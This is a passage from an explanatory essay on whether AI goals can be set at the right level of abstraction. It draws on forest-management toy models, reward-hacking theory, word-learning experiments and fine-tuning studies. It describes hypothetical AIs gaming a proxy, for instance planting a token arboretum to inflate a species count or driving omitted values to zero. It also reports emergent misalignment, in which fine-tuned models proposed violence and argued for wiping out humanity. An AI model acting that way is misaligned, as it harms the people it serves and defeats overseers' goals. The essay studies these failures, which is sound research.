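Some critics of the hypothesis argue that even physics has no single natural description, only a patchwork of theories, each accurate at its own scale and with its own basic concepts. These theories often fail to merge smoothly. For example, general relativity has one structure that measures both space and time, while the Newtonian theory it is supposed to approach has two separate ones. The critics infer that a mind trained on data from one scale might not develop the concepts that suit another. Today's AI systems may have concepts similar to ours only because they learn from human photographs and text.

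This is a serious objection to the idea that all minds will converge on one unified picture of the world. But the shared menu doesn't require a unified picture, because it can contain concepts from every theory. Abrupt breaks between theories would help keep those concepts separate, so the patchwork view may support Wentworth's expectation of gaps.

But the gaps between levels aren't always empty. The philosopher Robert Batterman points to cases that fall between theories, such as the bright lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool. A theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness along these lines. A wave theory predicts finite brightness and fine fringes, but the overall pattern is easiest to understand in terms of rays. Explaining the pattern requires concepts from both theories, and some that belong to neither.

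The critics also argue that observers have to choose a level of detail even for a gas. To calculate its entropy, physicists divide its possible states into small cells, and classical physics doesn't fix the size of the cells. The choice is mostly harmless here because, for a fixed number of molecules, smaller cells add the same constant to the entropy of every state, so the differences between states don't change.

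The breaks between physical theories do little to separate trees, species and ecosystems. All three are far too big for quantum effects to matter much at that level of description, and far too slow and light for relativity. If there are gaps between them, the causes must be biological. For example, the cells of one tree share a genome, and different species rarely interbreed.

### A measurement that would settle it

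The colour, photograph and dictionary studies varied the amount of detail but kept a single standard for what counted as an error. To test whether a wood has a few separate levels, researchers would have to vary the standard too. They could collect several years of data on the wood's trees, insects, soil and water, and choose a wide range of things to predict before looking for any levels. These might include the growth of a single tree, the genetic variety of the yews, the number of birds and the run-off after a storm, each over periods from a week to several decades.

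For each prediction, the researchers would calculate the best summary at many closely spaced values of β and note each threshold at which the summary began to make a new distinction. The key figure would be the ratio between consecutive thresholds. In the earlier example with lifetimes of a day, a year and a century, the largest ratio was about 10²⁶, while the overlapping lifetimes gave ratios between about 1.4 and 20.

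The researchers would need artificial data with similar correlations but no clusters, to check that their method didn't find levels where there were none. They should also allow summaries that vary continuously, since Chaabouni and colleagues' results suggest that discrete words can create categories by themselves. In a parallel test on neural networks, they could follow one concept at a time through dictionaries of closely spaced sizes and compare networks trained on different data.

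If the ratios were large and the thresholds separated the same levels for nearly every prediction, the levels would be few and separate in the sense Wentworth needs. If the ratios were large but different predictions produced different levels, as with the inspector, the botanist and the surveyor, each purpose would have a clear level but the wood would have no single list of levels. If the ratios were small for most predictions, the wood would be closer to a continuum.

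## What goes wrong when the level is too coarse or too fine

Even if the levels in a wood are clearly separate, an agency could still choose the wrong one. The harm depends on what the chosen level leaves out and on how hard the AI optimises. The six-by-six pixel game from *Abstractions are not Natural* is small enough that we can count the losses exactly.

### Two goals on one board

In that game, the "halves" program's target is a board with the top half black and the bottom half white, while the "square" program's target is a black central four-by-four square with a white rim. Each program scores a point for every pixel that matches its target.

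Suppose the halves program produces a perfect board. The square program's rules give that board 8 points for the black pixels in the upper part of the central square and 10 for the white pixels in the lower part of the rim. The total is 18 out of 36, the average score for a random board. Someone who could describe the board only in terms of its top and bottom halves could score at most 20 under the square program's rules, by making both halves white.

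The two programs describe the board in equal detail, since each divides it into two regions. A program has to divide the board both ways to serve both goals.

| Region | Pixels | Colour for the halves goal | Colour for the square goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper rim | 10 | Black | White |
| Upper centre | 8 | Black | Black |
| Lower centre | 8 | White | Black |
| Lower rim | 10 | White | White |

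A third goal might split each of these regions again, and *n* two-way divisions can produce up to 2ⁿ regions. Six divisions are enough to separate every pixel, because three can identify the row and three the column. The description is then a list of pixels, with no abstraction left. It can express every possible goal, but anyone specifying a goal has to name 36 colours instead of two.

That is the worst case. If six goals all depended on the same division, two regions would serve them all. Defenders of the hypothesis expect real goals to share most of their divisions. A program could also store six short rules for dividing the board without listing every region the rules create.

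As one commenter replied, programs that shared a board would have reason to learn each other's regions. They would compete for the 18 pixels in the upper rim and lower centre, and the halves program would do better if it took into account that its opponent kept turning the rim white. But it would use that information to defend its own score. The reply therefore explains how an agent could learn another agent's concepts, but not why it would adopt them as goals. It also doesn't help a newcomer who knows both sets of regions interpret the instruction "tidy the board".

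### When a coarse description is enough

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them, have worked out when an agent can safely ignore detail. They usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A state abstraction sorts the states into groups and treats each group as a single state.

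The standard account is *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006). *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers, summarises it and lists five kinds of abstraction. Each kind groups states only if they match in a particular respect. The table shows whether an agent that sees only the groups can still find the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions.

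| States in a group must share | Can the agent find the best policy by planning? | Can it find the best policy by trial and error? |
|---|---|---|
| Their rewards and their chances of leading to each group | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but its estimates may never settle |
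| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes these kinds of abstraction as a hierarchy, from the finest, which preserves the whole model, to the coarsest, which preserves only the best action. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves a similar ordering for agents that can't see the full state and must rely on their history of observations.

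All five kinds depend on the reward. For example, a wood might have spruces and yews, some of them infested with beetles. An infested tree dies unless someone treats it, and treatment always works but subtracts 0.2 points. One manager gets a point for every living tree, and another only for every living yew. The table gives the value of leaving each tree alone and of treating it.

| Tree | Goal of living trees: leave / treat | Goal of living yews: leave / treat |
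|---|---|---|
| Healthy spruce | 1 / 0.8 | 0 / −0.2 |
| Infested spruce | 0 / 0.8 | 0 / −0.2 |
| Healthy yew | 1 / 0.8 | 1 / 0.8 |
| Infested yew | 0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.8 |

A manager who wants living trees can ignore the species and needs only two groups, healthy and beetle-infested. A manager who wants living yews can ignore whether a spruce is infested and needs three groups: spruces, healthy yews and infested yews. An AI that might have to serve either manager needs to distinguish all four combinations of species and health.

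The same example shows why preserving only the best action can be a mistake. The manager who wants yews does best to leave healthy yews and all spruces alone, so these trees would all go into one group. But if the manager later has to choose between planting a yew and planting a spruce, both choices lead to that group and look equally good.

An abstraction could avoid depending on the goal by preserving everything the agent observes. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the finest kind of abstraction this way, requiring states in a group to produce the same observations and the same transitions. For an AI with good sensors in a real forest, hardly any two states would share a group.

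Walsh and colleagues also propose a method for reusing an abstraction on new tasks. It keeps any feature that mattered in at least one earlier task, much as the pixel board has to keep every division that some goal uses. Their guarantees assume a large sample of earlier tasks. If the sample is small or the new task is rare, the method may drop a feature the new task needs.

Keeping every detail also causes problems. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) observe that finer abstractions represent a problem more faithfully but are harder to estimate from limited data. Konidaris (2019) describes the resulting dilemma for a general agent, which needs rich senses and a wide range of movements to solve many kinds of problem, but can feasibly solve many of them only with a description made for the task. A capable AI would therefore probably use several levels, so we can't infer that a level is the intended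 one just because the AI uses it.

### An abstraction is only as good as the questions

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, makes the dependence on purpose part of the definition. An abstraction is a small set of summaries that someone uses to answer questions about a system, and it "leaks" to the extent that the answers are wrong. To measure the leak, Millidge takes the most noncommittal guess about the system that fits the summary, and compares the answers it gives with the true ones:

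leak(a) = Σ p(Q) · D[Q(true system) ‖ Q(guess from a)]

Here a is the summary, Q is a question, p(Q) is how much that question counts, and D measures how far apart the two answers are.

Suppose someone knows only that a forest covers 1,000 hectares in a region with 40 tree species. The most noncommittal guess gives each species an equal share. If the forest is all spruce, this summary loses no information about the area, but it loses log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, about which species grows on a randomly chosen hectare.

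A summary is perfect for every possible question only if it is enough to reconstruct the system's whole probability distribution, and few short summaries meet that standard. But Millidge also expects many systems to have "natural" abstractions that answer a wide range of questions. For example, many random influences added together tend to produce a bell curve, which anyone can describe with an average and a spread. Millidge offers this as an intuitive argument, and it fits well with the idea of a shared menu. The argument doesn't determine the values of p(Q), which set how much an error about species matters compared with an error about area.

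### Two plans for a forest

Suppose an agency has told its AI to protect a forest, and the AI is considering two plans. Plan A keeps 900 hectares of old woodland with 40 tree species. Plan B replaces it with 1,000 hectares of a single fast-growing species. Plan B is better by total cover, but plan A is better by number of species.

If the agency had chosen total cover as the level, it couldn't correct the mistake by adjusting how much it values cover. Consider a third plan, C, with 900 hectares of one species. Plans A and C have the same cover, so for any function f,

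f(cover of A) = f(cover of C)

No later analysis of this number can reveal the loss of 39 species. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (2020) notes more generally that abstraction discards information and may leave an agent unable to represent some of the best policies.

A finer level keeps the distinction, but then the agency has to decide what it is worth. If each species is worth *w* hectares of cover, plan A is better when

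900 + 40w > 1,000 + w

which means that *w* must be more than about 2.6 hectares. This formula treats all species alike. If some matter more than others, the agency needs 40 weights, and if the value of one species depends on which others are present, there are 780 pairs to consider as well. At 400 trees per hectare, a separate weight for every tree in the old woodland would take 360,000 numbers. This is the value-specification problem again, in a vocabulary of trees.

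If the agency tried to avoid the work by giving every tree the same weight, the AI would choose the plantation, because plan B has 400,000 trees and plan A has only 360,000. It would make the same choice if it measured total cover. A goal stated in terms of individual trees can match either of the coarser goals, but only with the right weights. To match the species count, for example, the agency would have to give one point for the first tree of each species and nothing for the rest.

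So a level that is too coarse is harder to correct than one that is too fine. If it is too coarse, the AI's goal leaves out what the agency cares about, and somebody has to go back to the forest and measure it. A level that is too fine includes that information, and the agency can revise the weights if they are wrong. The extra detail also takes more bits to store, as the rate-distortion trade-off implies.

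This makes detail valuable in the AI's model of the forest, but a detailed goal isn't necessarily safer. An AI that valued each existing tree for its own sake might remove any seedling that could grow to shade an older neighbour, leaving no young trees to replace the old ones.

The agency may not need precise weights. If it thinks a species is worth between 5 and 50 hectares, plan A wins throughout that range. To choose between the two plans, it only needs to know whether a species is worth more than 2.6 hectares. The difficulty grows when the AI can invent its own plans.

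### Agreeing to "make the world good"

Some people hope to avoid the choice by using a level so general that everyone's goals coincide. Someone who loves pizza and someone who loves seafood want different dinners, but both want tasty food. At a high enough level, perhaps nearly everyone wants something like human flourishing.

A critic answered by taking this to the extreme. Suppose we describe the world with only two states, "good" and "bad", and two actions, "stay" and "swap". Everyone then has the same policy, which is to stay if the world is good and swap if it is bad. But two people who disagree completely about which real situations are good will also disagree about what to do. The two-state description hides this disagreement because it leaves out which real situations count as "good".

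A defender of the hope replied with a toy model that has six possible outcomes, *a* to *f*. An objective way of grouping them puts *a*, *b* and *c* together. Within that group, one person likes *a* best and *c* least, and another has the opposite order, but both consider *d*, *e* and *f* far worse. They can agree to aim for the first group, and even a random choice from it would leave both fairly happy.

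Whether that works depends on how large the differences are. If one person values *a*, *b* and *c* at 10, 9 and 8, the other values them at 8, 9 and 10, and both value everything else at 0, a random choice from the group gives each of them 9 points on average. If the values are 10, 5 and 1 for one and 1, 5 and 10 for the other, the average falls to about 5.3. They still agree that the group is better than everything else, but each has much more reason to argue about which of the three is chosen. The critic gave the example of a person and a flatworm. Both would prefer the present world to one designed to be bad for them, but the person would not be content with the flatworm's ideal world.

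The defender also denied that "good" and "bad" are objective states of a system the way natural abstractions are supposed to be. That answers the extreme version of the objection, because the shared menu would contain patterns in the world, not judgments about them. For example, "woodland" and "car park" are different patterns whether or not anyone likes trees, and nearly everyone in the agency could agree to prefer the woodland. But plans A and B both count as woodland, so this agreement doesn't help the AI choose between them.

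### When a wrong level does harm

A coarse goal is harmless if the details it ignores don't change which plan is best. If every available plan keeps the same 40 species, the agency loses nothing by asking for more cover. The goal can also be harmless if the ignored details vary but matter little. If a species is worth only one hectare, plan B is better, by 1,001 to 940. If a species is worth ten hectares, plan A is worth 1,300 and plan B only 1,010, so the agency loses the equivalent of 290 hectares by asking for cover. To know whether the wrong level is harmless, the agency has to know something about its values, though much less than a full set of weights.

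*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy goal "unhackable" if no change that improves the proxy score can make things worse by the true goal. In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy counts each clean room equally. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives a higher score to cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than to cleaning the kitchen alone. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave out details if together they matter less than any one thing it counts.

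Even the safe version fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose cleaning the attic is really worth 1 and cleaning the kitchen is worth 2. Cleaning the attic for certain scores 1 on the proxy. Cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.9, and otherwise doing nothing, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is really worth 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal ranks all policies equally. But for a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

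This doesn't rule out every coarse goal, because the definition of a hackable proxy is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it puts any pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no AI would ever move from one to the other. In the cleaning example, a robot with enough time would clean all three rooms, which is best by both standards. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. But it often does, and they cite earlier experiments in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments, the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed.

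In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain why early success can turn into loss. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the AI's goal includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its goal ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the AI could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to improve one that its goal includes.

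Suppose a forest agency values the sum of tree cover and diversity, each measured in points, while its AI pursues cover alone. Resources limit the forest to states where cover² + diversity² is at most 100, so at that limit, each extra point of one requires giving up more of the other than the last point did.

| Stage | Cover | Diversity | Value to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 9 | 11 |
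| The AI has used up the spare resources | 4.4 | 9 | 13.4 |
| Best state for the agency | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| The AI has maximised cover | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Someone who checked on the forest during the first half of this process would see steady improvement. The AI's goal never changes, but pursuing it far enough does more harm than good. In this example, the damage stops when diversity reaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the damage can grow without limit if going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

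A finer goal can also fail under strong optimisation. Suppose the agency stops scoring plans by total cover alone and adds five hectares' worth of value for each species. Plan A is then worth 1,100 and plan B 1,005. But an inventive AI could plant 999 hectares of spruce and a one-hectare arboretum with 499 other species, which would score 3,500. A forester comparing a few sensible plans would probably never consider this, so the agency's rule would have worked well.

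Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that an AI with an incomplete goal can still do good if it holds every omitted attribute fixed. In their example, an AI that kept diversity at 9 would stop at a value of 13.4, which is better than where it started. A detailed description is useful here because the AI needs to know what to keep constant but not how much each thing is worth. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Some changes are also unavoidable, so someone has to decide which ones are acceptable.

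Their other remedy is to let people keep updating the goal. At each step the agency would tell the AI to improve whatever the agency currently cares about most, relative to the resources required, and would change the goal before the losses outweighed the gains. In the table, that would mean asking for cover at first and stopping when cover and diversity were equal. The guarantee requires the AI to move slowly, waste nothing and leave people free to change its instructions. The remedy also works much better for mistakes that people can undo. If the agency noticed its error after the AI had felled the old woodland, it would have to wait centuries for another.

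## Can examples single out the intended level?

An agency that struggles to describe the intended level could try to identify it with examples. Picking one of 8 levels takes only 3 bits of information. If the level is a continuous setting, such as how many hectares of cover a species is worth, specifying it to one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and each additional setting takes another 10 to the same precision.

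The agency still has to find examples that provide those bits. A photograph of a yew fits "yews", "conifers" and "trees" equally well. An AI that only ruled out concepts that an example contradicted could still have all three left after seeing a thousand photographs of yews.

### Suspicious coincidences

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) explain in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* how a learner can learn more from such examples. Suppose someone points at four Dalmatians and calls each one a "fep". The word could still mean "dog", but then it would be a strange coincidence that all four were Dalmatians.

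To make this precise, they assume that the speaker picks examples at random from everything the word covers. If a concept *h* has |*h*| members, the probability of seeing a particular series of *n* examples, X, is

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as all the examples belong to *h*, and zero otherwise. This is the size principle. The learner multiplies this probability by the concept's prior, which is how plausible the concept seemed before any examples.

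Suppose a small wood has 1,000 trees, including 100 conifers, 10 of which are yews. The agency shows photographs of yews to an AI that starts with equal priors for the concepts "tree", "conifer" and "yew".

| Photographs, all of yews | "Yews" | "Conifers" | "Trees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| One | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| Three | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

One photograph of a yew favours "yews" over "conifers" by 10 to 1, and three favour it by 1,000 to 1. Random examples can also reveal a broad concept. If the agency means all trees and its first photograph shows a yew, there is only a 1% chance that the next two will both show conifers, and a single oak would rule out both "yews" and "conifers".

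Unequal priors slow the process but don't stop it. If the AI at first considers "trees" 200 times as likely as "yews", it will still favour "trees" by 2 to 1 after one yew. After three yews it will favour "yews" by 5,000 to 1.

### Feps, blicks and daxes

Xu and Tenenbaum tested these predictions on 22 university students and, in a later version, on 36 children aged three and four. A puppet who spoke another language gave a made-up name to one or three objects, and the participants had to pick out the other objects with that name. The examples were animals, vegetables or vehicles. The table shows how often participants extended the name to other objects of the same everyday kind, such as other dogs, and to the wider category, such as other animals.

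| Examples | Adults: same kind | Adults: wider category | Children: same kind | Children: wider category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three of one narrow type (three Dalmatians) | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three of one kind (three different dogs) | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three from the wider category (three different animals) | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Three examples were enough to move most people to the narrowest level that fit. In the children's version, the experimenter named the object three times for the group that saw only one, so both groups heard the word equally often. Only the children who saw three different objects narrowed the meaning, as the size principle predicts.

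After one example, adults strongly preferred the everyday level, while children's preference for it was much weaker. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people may acquire this preference as they learn how others use words. An AI could acquire it the same way from human writing, and would then often guess the right level for "dog" from a single example. It is less clear that people share a preferred level for "protect the forest".

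The size principle also requires a short list of candidate concepts. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave every possible set of objects the same prior would always conclude that a word covers only the examples it has seen. The shared set of natural abstractions would supply this list, as it may for children learning words. If the intended level isn't among the candidates, more examples will only make the learner more confident in a wrong one.

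### Who chose the examples

In a separate study, Xu and Tenenbaum varied who picked the examples. In one condition, the experimenter chose three similar objects and named them all. In the other, the experimenter named one object and promised the child a sticker for finding two more. To be safe, the children picked two that looked much like the first. The three examples were essentially the same in both conditions, but the children who picked their own extended the word to the wider kind. Adults behaved the same way.

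This is rational because a child who doesn't know the word can't randomly sample the things it covers, so the lack of variety in the examples isn't a suspicious coincidence. The probability of the examples is then the same for every concept that fits them, and the child relies on prior beliefs to choose among those concepts.

The same problem could easily arise in the wood. The agency's photographer might like old yews, or the yews might be next to the car park. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the photographer would have photographed yews whatever the agency meant. However many yews it then sees, "yews" can never become more than 10 times as likely as "trees", because such a photographer would have taken the same pictures if the agency had meant "trees".

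Counterexamples avoid this difficulty. Xu and Tenenbaum note that one Dalmatian that is a fep and one Labrador that isn't are enough to rule out "dog". In the wood, a yew marked "yes" and a pine marked "no" leave only "yews" among the three candidates. But the agency can choose the pine only if it already knows that "conifers" is a rival interpretation, and it can mark the pine "no" only if it knows it doesn't mean conifers.

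### Whether language models notice the coincidence

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested five language models on a number game. A computer program produces numbers such as 93, 43, 83 and 53, and the player must say which others it might produce. People strongly favour numbers ending in 3 over odd numbers in general. By default, the models showed no strong tendency to prefer the narrower concept as examples accumulated, either with numbers or in a similar game with cities, even though they had the relevant facts about both.

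The tendency appeared when the prompt listed properties of each number, such as being even or a power of 2. GPT-4o's answers then matched people's almost perfectly. This gives some support to the idea of a shared menu, because it suggests that the models could use the size principle once they were given the candidates.

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of numbers to the reasoning model o1-mini and got a somewhat different result. After one example, o1-mini rarely accepted any other number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property with the example. The model behaved most like a learner that ignores priors and picks whichever concept makes the examples most probable, and least like one that checks only whether a concept fits them. So it seems to have been sensitive to the size of concepts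 but to have lacked the priors that let people generalise from one example. If such a learner were shown one yew as an example of what to protect, it might protect only that tree.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. A stronger model may well play these games better, but it would still depend on the agency to choose informative examples.

### Cases on which every level agrees

Many of the examples an AI learns from are decisions rather than members of a concept. Suppose the agency trains its AI on records of what its foresters did in ordinary years, when they mended fences, put out fires and kept cars off the roots. An AI would have done much the same whether it aimed to protect individual trees, species, the ecosystem or total cover. The size principle doesn't help, because the weather and the visitors, not the foresters' goal, determined which situations arose. Every record is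 equally probable under all four goals, so even after a thousand records the AI is left with its prior.

The records would help if they included a deciding case, one where the candidate levels lead to different actions. If beetle outbreaks happen in one year out of 50, there is a 67% chance that 20 years of records contain none. The agency would need about 150 years of records for a 95% chance of including one. Some deciding cases, such as planting a tiny arboretum to raise the species count, would never appear in any record because only an AI would think of them.

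In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues studied what networks do when their training contains no deciding cases. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Every string labelled "true", such as (()), had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested. Every "false" string failed both tests. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree only on strings like ))((, which Li and colleagues kept for the final test.

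All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in their training data. On the deciding strings, one group of networks counted brackets, another checked the nesting, and a small third group looked only at the first bracket. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers could learn either counting or nesting, depending on the training settings, their random starting weights and the random order of the data. A standard penalty on large weights made two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting but three-layer networks more likely to learn counting.

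The clusters support Wentworth's expectation of gaps, since few networks learned a mixture of the two rules. But they also show that similar networks trained on identical examples can end up on different sides of a gap. Engineers also can't assume that a network will learn the simplest rule and that this rule will be the intended one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example in which the training data contain every string of zeros and ones up to four digits long, and the correct answer is "yes" only for 01 and 0011. The intended rule might be "some zeros, then equally many ones", but a list of the two strings can be shorter than a program for that rule. In that case, the list is the simplest rule that fits the data, and it wrongly answers "no" for 000111.

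Li and colleagues could predict fairly well which rule a network would apply to the deciding strings by looking at which brackets it paid attention to in familiar ones. With similar tools, engineers might discover before any beetles arrived that an AI had learned the wrong level. But some of the parts of the network that signalled the nesting rule worked against it, so such a signal wouldn't necessarily lead engineers to the concept they need for retargeting the search.

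### How many judgements the agency has to make

When an example is a deciding case, somebody has to say what the AI should do. In the wood, this is a value judgement, because no fact about beetles determines what the AI should prioritise. The critics are right that examples don't remove the need for such judgements.

However, the agency may not need many examples. Each of the four levels calls for a different response to the beetles, so a single answer is enough to choose between them. Giving that answer is also much easier than stating the agency's values. An official may be sure that the last yews matter more than the spruces without being able to say what a species is worth, much as people can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule.

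The agency would need many more answers if it had to set weights as well as choose a level. At 10 bits each, weights for the old woodland's 40 species would take about 400 yes-or-no answers, and weights for all its trees would take 3.6 million. If officials got one answer in ten wrong, each answer would provide about half a bit, so the totals would roughly double. An agency that could answer all these questions consistently would, in practice, already have specified its values for the wood.

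Few decisions need weights that precise, as the choice between the old woodland and the plantation showed. The harder problem is knowing how each answer applies to new situations. Like "save rare species" in a charter, "save the yews" has several readings that all fit the official's answer about the beetles but lead to different actions if someone offers to move the yews to a botanical garden. The agency may therefore have to keep judging cases for as long as the AI keeps inventing plans.

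### What narrow training teaches

Experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, show which level real systems learn when no example decides between the levels. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known one, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several language models to write code with security holes. The models then also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of Qwen2.5 built for coding. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the replies included suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash and arguments for wiping out humanity.

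The training examples couldn't separate "write insecure code" from "harm people in general", because every request was for code, and both rules lead to the same response to those requests. A person who knew the size principle might have expected the models to learn only the first rule, since it is narrower and fits every example. But the models were trained only on how to respond to the requests they were given, so the choice of requests didn't favor the narrower rule.

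Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and the broad misbehaviour didn't appear. The code had the same kind of flaws, but a short statement of why the user wanted it made "harm people" a poor explanation, which more examples of insecure code could not have done.

Later work suggests that networks learn the broad lesson more easily. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found general misalignment much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, using measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrower result by training a model on risky financial advice under several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, which can push a network towards different solutions. No schedule produced a model that had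 learned the advice equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are rare, since they tried one model on one dataset and changed only the schedule.

The training examples don't have to be harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with defensible right-leaning or left-leaning answers in dry academic prose. Each model's views shifted in the direction of its training on criminal justice, the environment and even holidays and food. When asked open questions, such as what it thought of a particular group of people, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Its answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

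The models had therefore changed in more than economics, but not in everything. Graham and colleagues think the models inferred the sort of person who would give such answers. That sort of person is a recognisable human concept, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict, but probably not at the level that someone adapting a model for economics questions would want. The shift also depended on tone, and was weaker when the same answers were in a chatty assistant's style.

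### How much the result varies

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible), the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Model size didn't explain the differences. Models trained on the same requests with good answers hardly shifted.

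The results at both ends of the range may be misleading. Qwen may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method adjusted only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Even so, the other six models ranged from 0.079 to 0.306, a wide spread for models trained on the same examples.

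The broad lesson also varied between models. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the usual short test for emergent misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviours. "Harmful in general" therefore covers several concepts that fit the same examples.

A single model can even change levels during its original training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave saved versions of the OLMo3 models a few sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. The largest model was right 81% of the time in one saved version, 0% in the next, and 82% soon afterwards, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed steady. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive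 versions on insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

It remains unclear how many deciding cases would correct a model that learned too broad a lesson. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples initially seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on response length. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, the political shift survived when they mixed generic material into the training data, but generic material may not contain any questions on which the narrow and broad lessons disagree.

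### Stopping at the first abstraction that works

In 2022, Steiner gave a reason to expect this kind of variation. Training rewards a network for solving a problem, and finding a second solution brings no further reward. The network may therefore stop at the first abstraction that works, which can depend on its starting point. Steiner calls this laziness and expects it to make both people and networks miss a sizeable fraction of the abstractions that most agents would find useful.

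He makes an exception for vital abstractions, those a task requires. A network that lacked one would perform badly, so engineers could detect the lack from its score. But he suspects that the vital abstractions for dealing with people are basic ones like "discrete object", and that nothing as specific as "human values" is among them. He also thinks some laziness is useful, because it saves effort and may keep a network from strange solutions that a more thorough search would find.

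Wentworth replied that he means something between "useful" and "vital". Natural abstractions are roughly the ones that distributed systems converge on when they are produced by local selection pressures, as in evolution and the training of networks. Some useful structures can't be reached by improving a system in small steps, and he doesn't count those as natural. This answers the objection that the hypothesis assumes perfectly thorough minds. It also makes convergence under ordinary training part of the definition, so cases where similar networks trained on the same data learn different abstractions need explaining.

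Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, provide such a case. They trained 278 small networks on statements about the distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities, without giving the cities' coordinates. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and their final training losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then trained each network on a new task about angles, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Most networks learned the task well for the kinds of groups they were trained on, but on questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy across the networks ranged from 7% to 50%.

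The natural abstraction here is a single map of the world. Every statement the networks had seen came from that map, but most of the networks evidently hadn't formed a good enough one themselves. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park gave networks the true coordinates, and accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%, whereas scrambled coordinates didn't help.

Steiner's worry is therefore well founded for small networks, which can do well in training without the most natural concept. But the coordinates also show how much a good concept helps, since networks given the right map learned to generalise correctly from the same kind of examples. Larger models may rely less on shallow solutions. Wen and colleagues found that the larger OLMo3 models behaved more consistently across datasets, though they still switched between shallow and general solutions on harder tasks.

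### Counting the deciding cases

Researchers could test whether examples can single out a level by counting how many deciding cases a model needs. They would write instructions with eight possible levels, choose one as the intended level, and start with training examples on which all eight agree. They would then add deciding cases one at a time, each with the answer that the intended level implies. After each addition, they would test the model on quite different kinds of deciding cases, including some that another AI found by searching for plans that would expose a mistake.

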